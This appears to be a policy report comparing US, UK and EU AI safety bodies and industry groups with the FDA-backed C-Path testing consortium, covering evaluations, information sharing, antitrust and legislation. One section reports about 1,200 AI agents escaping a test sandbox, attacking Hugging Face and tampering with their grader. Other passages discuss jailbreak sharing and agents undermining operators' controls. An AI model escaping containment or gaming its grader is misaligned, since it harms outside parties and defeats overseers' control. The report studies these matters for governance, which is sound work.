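Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The founding notice cites 15 U.S.C. § 3710a as part of NIST's authority for the consortium. That statute allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and know-how, and to accept money from its partners, but not to pay them, so NIST cannot use a CRADA to finance a member's experiments.

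A company normally keeps the rights to an invention that its employees make alone. In return, the government receives a free licence to use it for research and other government purposes. If a NIST employee helps make the invention, NIST must offer its partners licensing rights that together amount to an exclusive licence in an agreed field. Like the patent rules at C-Path and FNIH, this favours members over outsiders.

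The statute also forbids the government from disclosing trade secrets that a partner hands over during the research. For up to five years, the laboratory can withhold similar information that the joint work produces. These rules keep a developer's secrets from the public, but to keep them from rivals in the same working group, the developer has to rely on the terms of its agreement or not share them. C-Path, by contrast, holds its members' data itself.

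Applicants get less protection than members. NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest because it would not treat anything in the letters as proprietary.

NIST closely controls who takes part. According to its *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026), a member must name in its CRADA every employee who contributes, including those who help only informally or temporarily. A new person cannot contribute until NIST has signed an amendment.

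The agency also limits what members may say about the consortium. Under the amended CRADA of 2026, a member may publish one prescribed statement, which includes a warning that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product. Members may repost NIST's own announcements. A member planning to publish an opinion article is supposed to send the draft to NIST for review and clearance.

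The rule stops companies from using NIST's name in advertisements, which a measurement agency has good reason to do, but it also requires members to get NIST's permission before criticizing the consortium's work. In 2023, NIST had promised that the work would be "open and transparent".

### New names and a wider remit

The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI in June 2025. The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop described this as part of a continuing shift in the agency's approach to AI under President Trump.

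The change shows in a sentence that appears in both founding documents. In 2023, NIST wanted the consortium to find techniques and metrics that would promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST kept most of the sentence in its Federal Register notice of May 2026 but changed the goal to promoting "the development and use of AI" (NIST, 2026).

In a press release the same day, NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work while concentrating on measurement, innovation and adoption. It would also promote the use of American AI technology, although foreign organisations may still apply to join. C-Path's sponsors in Arizona had economic motives too, but a kidney test gives no advantage to companies from a particular country.

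NIST created six task groups for the new phase:

- one to draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use;
- one to develop tools for NIST's own programme on assessing the risks and effects of AI;
- one to identify gaps in the science of AI evaluation;
- one to study problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, together with the research agency of the US intelligence services;
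- one to write templates for documenting data, models and tests;
- one on chemical and biological security, restarted from the original consortium.

The US AI consortium has the closest thing to a route for getting a shared test accepted. Its members help to write a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that is as complete as possible. NIST then submits the draft to private standards organisations, which develop it through their own procedures. Unlike the FDA, these organisations do not review products, so companies can usually ignore the methods they publish.

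Other parts of the programme have little to do with safety. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice, lists agriculture, energy and law enforcement among the focus areas. NIST also reserved the right to form separate groups for national security research and to decide which members could join them. On its page for applicants, NIST says it chose some of the focus areas according to "current domestic priorities". Those priorities can change with an election, whereas C-Path could study kidney markers under three presidents.

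NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests they had slowed or stopped. By October the names had changed again because Trump had ordered executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the consortium became the NIST SI Consortium.

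The consortium had also added a group on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, its members commented on federal guidance for when agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. The guidance, which the centre wrote with two government security agencies, contains ten voluntary practices, such as confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. This was useful advice on an urgent problem, but the members could review it without pooling data.

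### CAISI's separate agreements with developers

Developers share unreleased models with NIST under separate agreements with CAISI; joining the consortium does not require it. In the first two agreements, dating from August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI promised the institute access to new models before and after release, according to ExecutiveGov's *US AI Safety Institute Inks Research & Testing Agreements With OpenAI, Anthropic*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

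Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

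These agreements put CAISI in a similar position to the FDA's reviewers, who can see the same toxic effect in several companies' files. If all five developers' models gave dangerous help with the same laboratory procedure, CAISI might be the only organisation to know. When NIST announced the agreements, it said they supported information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, but it did not describe any way for one developer to learn what CAISI had found in another's model.

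Outsiders have also been learning less. In August 2026, members of Congress began to ask why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press article in Spanish. That month the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The White House had disclosed neither the document nor the measurements it would use, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

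The Associated Press article also describes a weak organisation. The centre receives $10 million a year, less than half of what the FDA gave C-Path in the year to June 2025. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

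Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Who will see the results matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to hand over an unprotected model.

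### What developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). They promised to share good practices with one another, lawmakers and researchers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. No government agency has a seat, although the Forum joined NIST's consortium as a founding member.

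The four founders and several philanthropic partners also committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024 and was still announcing new recipients in December 2025. The sum is tiny compared with the developers' budgets, but it equals a year of CAISI's funding.

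The Forum took 20 months to agree on terms for exchanging sensitive information. All its members signed the agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent a year defining what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

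- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards;
- attempts to break into models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A company that discovers a jailbreak that also works on its competitors' models can fix its own model first and then warn the others, who can act the same day. It gives up little by sharing, and every developer gains if a rival avoids a scandal that might bring new restrictions on them all. This is probably why the AI companies didn't need a regulator to start sharing. The drug companies' shared tests cost more to validate and were worth much less without the FDA's acceptance.

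In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on biology and computer security questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum did not say how many warnings members had exchanged or give an example of a model that became safer because of one. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published jailbreak helps attackers, but it also prevents anyone outside the member companies from judging how much they share.

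The Forum's founders had asked it to set up secure channels with governments as well as between companies. Its 2025 agreement covered only members. In 2026 it planned to test sharing with other AI developers first, and to build channels to governments "as needed".

The Forum's published work is easier to assess. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports issued by the end of July 2026. They cover topics including third-party assessments, biological safety tests and the thresholds at which a developer should add safeguards. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles, which accurately describes the state of the field. One brief deals with adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model to copy its abilities. Copying can remove safeguards, but it also takes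 business from the Forum's members, so they had a commercial reason to study it.

The Forum has since drafted something closer to a shared measuring tool. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a scale for rating jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks, based loosely on the one security teams use for software flaws. It combines the severity of a jailbreak with how easily people could find and use it. The scale gives the most weight to how much capability an attacker gains. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on that measure, even if the model should have refused the request.

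The scale would give all developers the same vocabulary, so "critical" would mean roughly the same thing at one company as at another. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and has advised companies not to rely on it before then. The scale could serve AI developers as the kidney markers served drug companies, though the Forum's members would still decide whether to use it.

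### The plan for a standards authority

Three of the founders want a stronger organisation. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had originally wanted federal oversight.

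Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can expel people from the industry. Its power comes from federal law, which requires most brokerage firms to belong to it and puts it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI authority without such a law could discipline only the companies that chose to join, and they could leave. It would also resemble C-Path less than the Forum does, since C-Path develops tests but does not supervise the companies that use them.

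### Britain's institute and the Alignment Project

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, judging by the Associated Press's comparison. Like CAISI, it tests models with their developers' consent. It has also released Inspect, a free software framework that any developer or researcher can use to build and run such tests.

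The UK AI Security Institute's main work as a convener is the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and remain under human control. The government announced it in July 2025 with about £15 million. The partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached about £27 million and the institute announced grants for about 60 projects.

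Through the fund, fierce competitors support the same research, which was one of C-Path's founding purposes. The institute runs the fund and sells no AI models, so it can support a project that shows a flaw in a sponsor's approach. But the sponsors contribute money or computing power, and most of the research takes place in universities and other outside organisations, so a developer can pay for a study of deceptive models without sharing test results for its own models.

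The drug companies in the Biomarkers Consortium's adiponectin project went further by pooling results from their own trials. The Alignment Project is better suited to questions that nobody can yet answer, because the developers' archives may not contain the evidence needed to answer them.

### Where the AI bodies differ from C-Path

| | C-Path | NIST consortium | CAISI testing agreements | Frontier Model Forum | UK institute |
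|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial neutrality** | Sells no drugs | NIST sells no AI, but promotes American AI | CAISI sells no AI | Developers set it up and govern it | Sells no AI |
| **Funding** | The FDA, companies, foundations and other donors | NIST's budget and members' contributions | CAISI's budget | Developers; charities also support its grant fund | The government; developers and charities also support its grant fund |
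| **Official body's role** | The FDA advises, funds and judges | NIST runs it | CAISI tests models | None | The institute tests models and runs the fund |
| **What rivals share** | Test methods, toxicity data and trial records | Mostly expertise and comments | Models, with CAISI only | Jailbreaks, threats and warnings about dangerous capabilities | Money and computing power |
| **Who accepts the result** | The FDA or the European regulator | Private standards bodies, if they adopt a draft | No regulator | Members, if they choose | No regulator |

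NIST and the British institute both meet the narrow definition of a neutral third party, but each is part of a government that wants its AI industry to grow. In less than 18 months, the US government renamed NIST's AI centre, rewrote its mission and dismissed its head. C-Path has its own awkward tie to the FDA, but the FDA cannot do any of those things to it.

The government agency's role differs even more. NIST chooses the members of its consortium, sets the topics, writes the contract and approves public statements. The FDA only advised C-Path's first consortium, but it later judged the tests, and NIST has no comparable decision to make.

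The nearest AI equivalent to C-Path's first project would be a group of developers that exchanged their tests for a dangerous capability, ran each other's tests on their own models, and had a neutral organisation compare the results. CAISI has the technical staff for this and already works with five of the developers, but it deals with them one at a time. The Forum has a legal agreement that lets rivals share sensitive findings, but no independent organisation to hold the data. NIST's consortium has many members and a standard contract, but its task groups mainly write and review documents.

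DualChem, a test published in October 2026, shows how part of such a project could work. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, developed it with NIST's centre under a separate partnership that began in February 2025. The test contains 600 realistic chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on roughly 30 advanced models, which were generally right about half the time, with the best reaching about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a dangerous use.

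A single test for 30 models makes rivals' products comparable, which companies' private tests cannot do. But Scale is not a neutral third party in C-Path's sense, because Meta, which develops models of the kind Scale is testing, bought nearly half of it in 2025. C-Path's consortium reduced the risk of bias by having a second company try to reproduce the first company's results.

DualChem also shows why AI developers could not simply copy the FDA's qualification programme. A kidney marker works just as well after the FDA publishes the evidence for it, but an AI model may have been trained on a published test, in which case a high score means little. Scale has therefore kept DualChem's data private, and in July 2026 NIST began a programme that also evaluates models with hidden data. A shared AI test needs an organisation that every developer trusts to keep the questions secret, whereas C-Path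 could publish its methods once regulators had accepted them.

Secrecy makes it harder to decide when a test is good enough. Outside toxicologists can read the FDA's reasons for qualifying a marker and object to them. With a hidden test, developers and the public have to trust the organisation that holds the questions, or appoint independent experts to inspect them. Nobody has yet defined anything like a context of use for DualChem. A developer could cite a good DualChem result in its own safety report, but no US regulator has agreed to accept one as evidence that a model is safe to release.

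## Whether AI institutes have the leverage that made FDA convening work

The FDA had four kinds of leverage over the drug companies that worked with C-Path. It could refuse their products. It saw their failures in human trials, although it could not share what it saw. It could accept a shared test, which every developer could then rely on. It also gave the cooperation an official purpose that the companies' lawyers could cite. The US and British AI institutes cannot refuse a product or accept a test. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models sold in the EU, has leverage closer to the FDA's, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on those models until August 2026.

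### What each institute can do

Neither AI developers nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI did not make the decision when the US government blocked models in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways past their safeguards. CAISI had apparently run its own tests a few days earlier, and its head was reportedly briefed on the technology's capabilities. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence and that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the outcome.

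An American developer can therefore lose its market even with a good CAISI result. A drug company knows roughly which studies it must complete to satisfy the FDA, but Anthropic had no comparable list. In the same month, a presidential order created a voluntary framework for testing advanced models and ruled out requiring developers to get a license before release.

The UK AI Security Institute also has no regulatory powers, but it has more money and more influence within its government. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, which is about $15 million for the year, including a federal loan. Anthropic's safety document for Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute sees failures at rival companies, but only in models the companies choose to hand over.

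The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the office should learn about failures at several rivals.

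The Act also comes close to accepting a shared test. A developer that meets a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a developer can rely on a code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code the Commission published in 2025, but Meta refused.

| | FDA | CAISI | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
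| **Refuse a product** | Yes, before sale | No, although its parent department has used export controls | No | No approval before sale, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| **See rivals' failures** | Yes, once human trials begin | Only what developers share | Only what developers share | Yes, through compulsory incident reports and demands for documents |
| **Accept a shared test** | Yes, through qualification | No | No | Partly, through standards and codes |
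| **Give cooperation an official purpose** | Yes | Yes, but the purpose has changed with the government | Yes | Yes, under the Act |

### Why the missing gate could be fatal

The drug companies of 2006 hoped that FDA reviewers would rely on their kidney markers. An AI developer gains no market access by helping to validate a shared test, because it can already release its model based on its own tests, and a shared test would not speed up the release.

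In the invented example of the kidney test, each drug company spent 2 on a test that had a 70 percent chance of success and would be worth 10 if the FDA accepted it. Suppose AI developers also spend 2 each on a shared test for dangerous biological knowledge, with the same chance of success, but no authority will accept it. A working test is then worth only what a developer gains from making better decisions, say 2.5. The expected result is 0.7 × 2.5 − 2, a loss of 0.25, so a sensible developer would not take part. Exchanging jailbreaks, as the Frontier Model Forum's members do, costs far less and can be worthwhile even without an authority's acceptance.

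A developer can also end its agreement with CAISI and keep selling the same model, whereas a drug company that left C-Path's consortium still had to send its trial results to the FDA. An institute will therefore hesitate to ask for anything its partners strongly dislike, such as the results of tests their models failed. Private evaluators have a similar problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between them and the companies they assess.

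The argument is strong for expensive, long-running work like C-Path's. It is weaker if another law gives developers a reason to want a shared test, or if they have enough reasons of their own to want one.

### European and state law as a substitute

The EU's powers could help a convener, even one outside Europe, because the leading American developers also sell there. If the AI Office treated a test as good evidence of compliance, American companies would have a reason to validate it together, even in a consortium run by NIST. C-Path benefited similarly when the European regulator qualified its Parkinson's scan and the FDA did not.

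But unlike the FDA, the Commission can normally intervene only after a company has released its model, and a developer that dislikes the rules can delay its European launch and sell elsewhere. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations but doesn't specify a test that will satisfy the AI Office. Standards bodies would have to agree on a shared test before it became a harmonised standard, and by then the test could be obsolete.

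California, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

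California's law could make a shared test somewhat binding. If a developer wrote the test into its published framework and then skipped it, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law does not reward a developer for choosing a shared test over its own, and the penalty is small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere.

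Illinois's audits look more promising, because an auditor has to decide whether a developer's evidence is good enough. If all auditors asked for the same well-validated test, developers would have a reason to pay for it together. But an auditor who has to win clients might accept whatever test each client already uses. Congress could also override the state laws before the audits begin. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on severe AI risks introduced in July 2026, would replace the three states' frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to its co-author's office. Saxena (2026) describes the bill in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

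### What developers have done without a gate

Developers have let governments test unreleased models without being legally required to. The British institute's findings appear in the companies' own safety documents, so developers were willing to publish at least some unflattering results. This is more cooperation than one would expect from the argument that AI institutes lack leverage because they can't block a model's release.

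In August 2025 two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, reported that each had run its own safety tests on the other's public models after relaxing some of the outer safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarises the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behaved at least as well as its own, but that two general-purpose models showed "concerning behavior", especially in response to requests for misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the correct order of authority when instructions conflicted, but did less well against jailbreaks.

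Each company had published a competitor's criticism of its products. Neither stood to gain a regulator's approval, so reputation and curiosity must have been enough motivation. But the exercise was a small undertaking compared with validating a kidney marker, and it covered models that were already on sale. Unlike C-Path's members, the companies did not check whether each other's tests were reproducible, because each ran its own tests on the other's models.

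Voluntary access also depends on politics. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page about three of CAISI's testing agreements, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

### Candour and the aviation reports

People may tell a regulator less because they fear its power to deny approval. Drug companies were reluctant to show the FDA early genetic data for this reason. Aviation is a clearer example.

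On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, began to invite reports of near misses in 1975 and promised limited immunity. Pilots distrusted the offer because the same agency would read their reports and punish violations. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports, and NASA began doing so in April 1976. NASA staff remove names before sharing what they learn, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot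 reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

On this view, CAISI's lack of power over developers' products could be useful, because a developer might tell it about a failure that it would hide from a regulator. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic days after CAISI had tested the company's technology. Another developer could reasonably fear that handing over an unprotected model would give the department a reason to restrict it. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to a different department, mainly because Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth. The aviation case suggests that a better reason would be to separate CAISI from the export-control office.

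Aviation's voluntary reporting system also depends on a regulator's power to punish. Pilots report to NASA partly because doing so can protect them from FAA penalties. An AI institute can't offer companies similar protection if no regulator can penalize them. The best arrangement may be a strong regulator that keeps some distance from the people who collect the reports, as in aviation, although a company's lawyers may be more cautious about reporting than a pilot who fears a penalty.

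### Antitrust guidance and safe harbours

Rival developers also want to know what they can lawfully discuss. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the Justice Department said the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area.

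The loss probably mattered less to AI developers than to smaller companies. The old guidelines created "safety zones" for ventures whose members had no more than 20 percent of a market, and for joint research that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. A project that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have struggled to meet either condition. The developers mainly lost an official explanation of how the agencies would judge a project outside those zones.

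The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies for a safe harbour covering both AI security and AI safety, including problems such as made-up answers. It wanted to exclude agreements on prices or output and exchanges of sensitive information that a project did not need. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia objected to exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. The agencies had not issued a replacement by July, as AI Central noted in *The "Safety" Cartel*.

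The question became more urgent in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and said a limited antitrust exemption would help. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and compared their work to cooperation between airlines. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* also describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their technology. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

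Antitrust enforcers were sceptical of the industry's request for an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern but said none had asked. He also said the government was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

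Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defense. AI developers would face the same difficulty if they agreed to delay their models and argued that competition was dangerous.

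Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information from discussing commercial decisions. Developers can probably exchange jailbreaks, incident reports and methods of defence, as companies already do with computer viruses. Discussing release dates, spending on training or the pace of development is riskier. The research law that helped C-Path's members gives AI developers only partial protection, because it does not cover agreements to restrict output, and a joint pause could look like one.

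An institute could therefore lawfully help developers compare tests in several ways. It could publish the research plan, hold each company's results and return only combined findings, and keep minutes that a court could read later. It could also help the members notify the government of their venture, which would limit the damages they might have to pay. NIST's standard research contract adds protection for trade secrets. None of this would excuse a side agreement about release dates, because official encouragement does not exempt anyone from antitrust law, as the oil companies found in *Socony-Vacuum*.

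The members could also ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intended to challenge their plan. The department reopened its programme for these letters in July 2026 but withdrew a 1987 letter a month later (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter also does not stop a private company or a state from suing. For firmer protection, the President could use the Defense Production Act, which allows officially approved voluntary agreements for national defence and gives their members a defence against antitrust claims. CAISI could not grant this protection on its own.

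### What followed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

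Ten House members wrote to their leaders that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting", FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Vioxx had prompted similar complaints about a company's control over the evidence. After the letter, the House recessed through the midterm elections.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were already negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override some state laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. A developer could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would have given the Commerce Department real power to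 block models, but President Trump said existing powers were adequate.

Anthropic drafted a narrower version. Under its proposal, only a federal court in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The threat would have to be imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and involve at least $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of at least 50 people. By contrast, the FDA can stop a drug trial by telephone because the animal data are too thin. If developers could release models by default and be stopped only in an emergency, they would have little reason to want a shared test accepted.

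On 29 September Trump presented a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord created no regulator and no penalty. The FTC opened an investigation of the industry under its existing powers.

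Anthropic had gone further on 12 September, when Amodei promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Anthropic then gave that access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, one security specialist objected that six people could not audit such a company.

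Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the developers still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. C-Path faced the same problem of independence when Woosley tried to keep company money away from staff salaries.

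OpenAI's start was less encouraging. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about speaking to evaluators.

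On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding it merely dislikes, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

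METR now works inside two rival companies, so it may notice that both have the same problem when neither could know the other has it. The FDA can similarly compare companies' files, but METR sees only what its agreements allow and cannot require either company to fix the problem.

By 1 December Congress had not created any new power to block a model. The House Science Committee had approved a bill that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Transformer, the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and require a study of whether CAISI needs more authority. Representative Lori Trahan was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

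It is too early to conclude that the break-in will have less effect than Vioxx. Congress took almost three years to respond to the drug's withdrawal, and five months after the withdrawal the FDA had no new legal powers either. Democrats won both houses in November and say they want to regulate AI. But in 2007 Congress could attach the safety powers to a user-fee bill that it had to pass. The obvious equivalent now is the annual defence bill, and in November lawmakers were mainly trying to add rules on chip exports to it. The Democrats' new majorities are also well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

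### What an AI version of qualification would need

An AI counterpart to qualification would begin with a named evaluation, specified precisely enough that two laboratories could run it the same way. "Tests for biological risk" would be too vague. The description would have to include the version of the questions, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards were on. Anthropic and OpenAI switched off some safeguards when they tested each other's models, and a score from such a test means something different from a score for the finished product.

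The evaluation would also need a context of use. For example, it might be to show that a chat model without internet access gives a novice no more help with a listed set of laboratory procedures than published textbooks do. A good score would not support claims about an agent that can browse the web or order materials. The limits would have to be tight. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings.

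Rivals would then have to reproduce the results. One developer could run another's evaluation on its own models, while a neutral organisation held the secret questions and checked that both laboratories scored the same answers in the same way. Someone would also have to compare the scores with outside evidence, such as trials of novices attempting harmless versions of the procedures. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has begun to address the secrecy problem by working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems without exposing confidential data.

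Finally, some authority would have to make a binding commitment to accept the evaluation within its context of use. The European Commission is the best candidate, because it can already reward compliance with a standard and punish a developer that falls short. Illinois could tell its auditors to accept a listed test. CAISI could publish a list of accepted tests now, but no one would have to follow it. Any authority would also need to withdraw a test much faster than the FDA's process allows once new models had become too capable for the test to be useful or had learned the answers.

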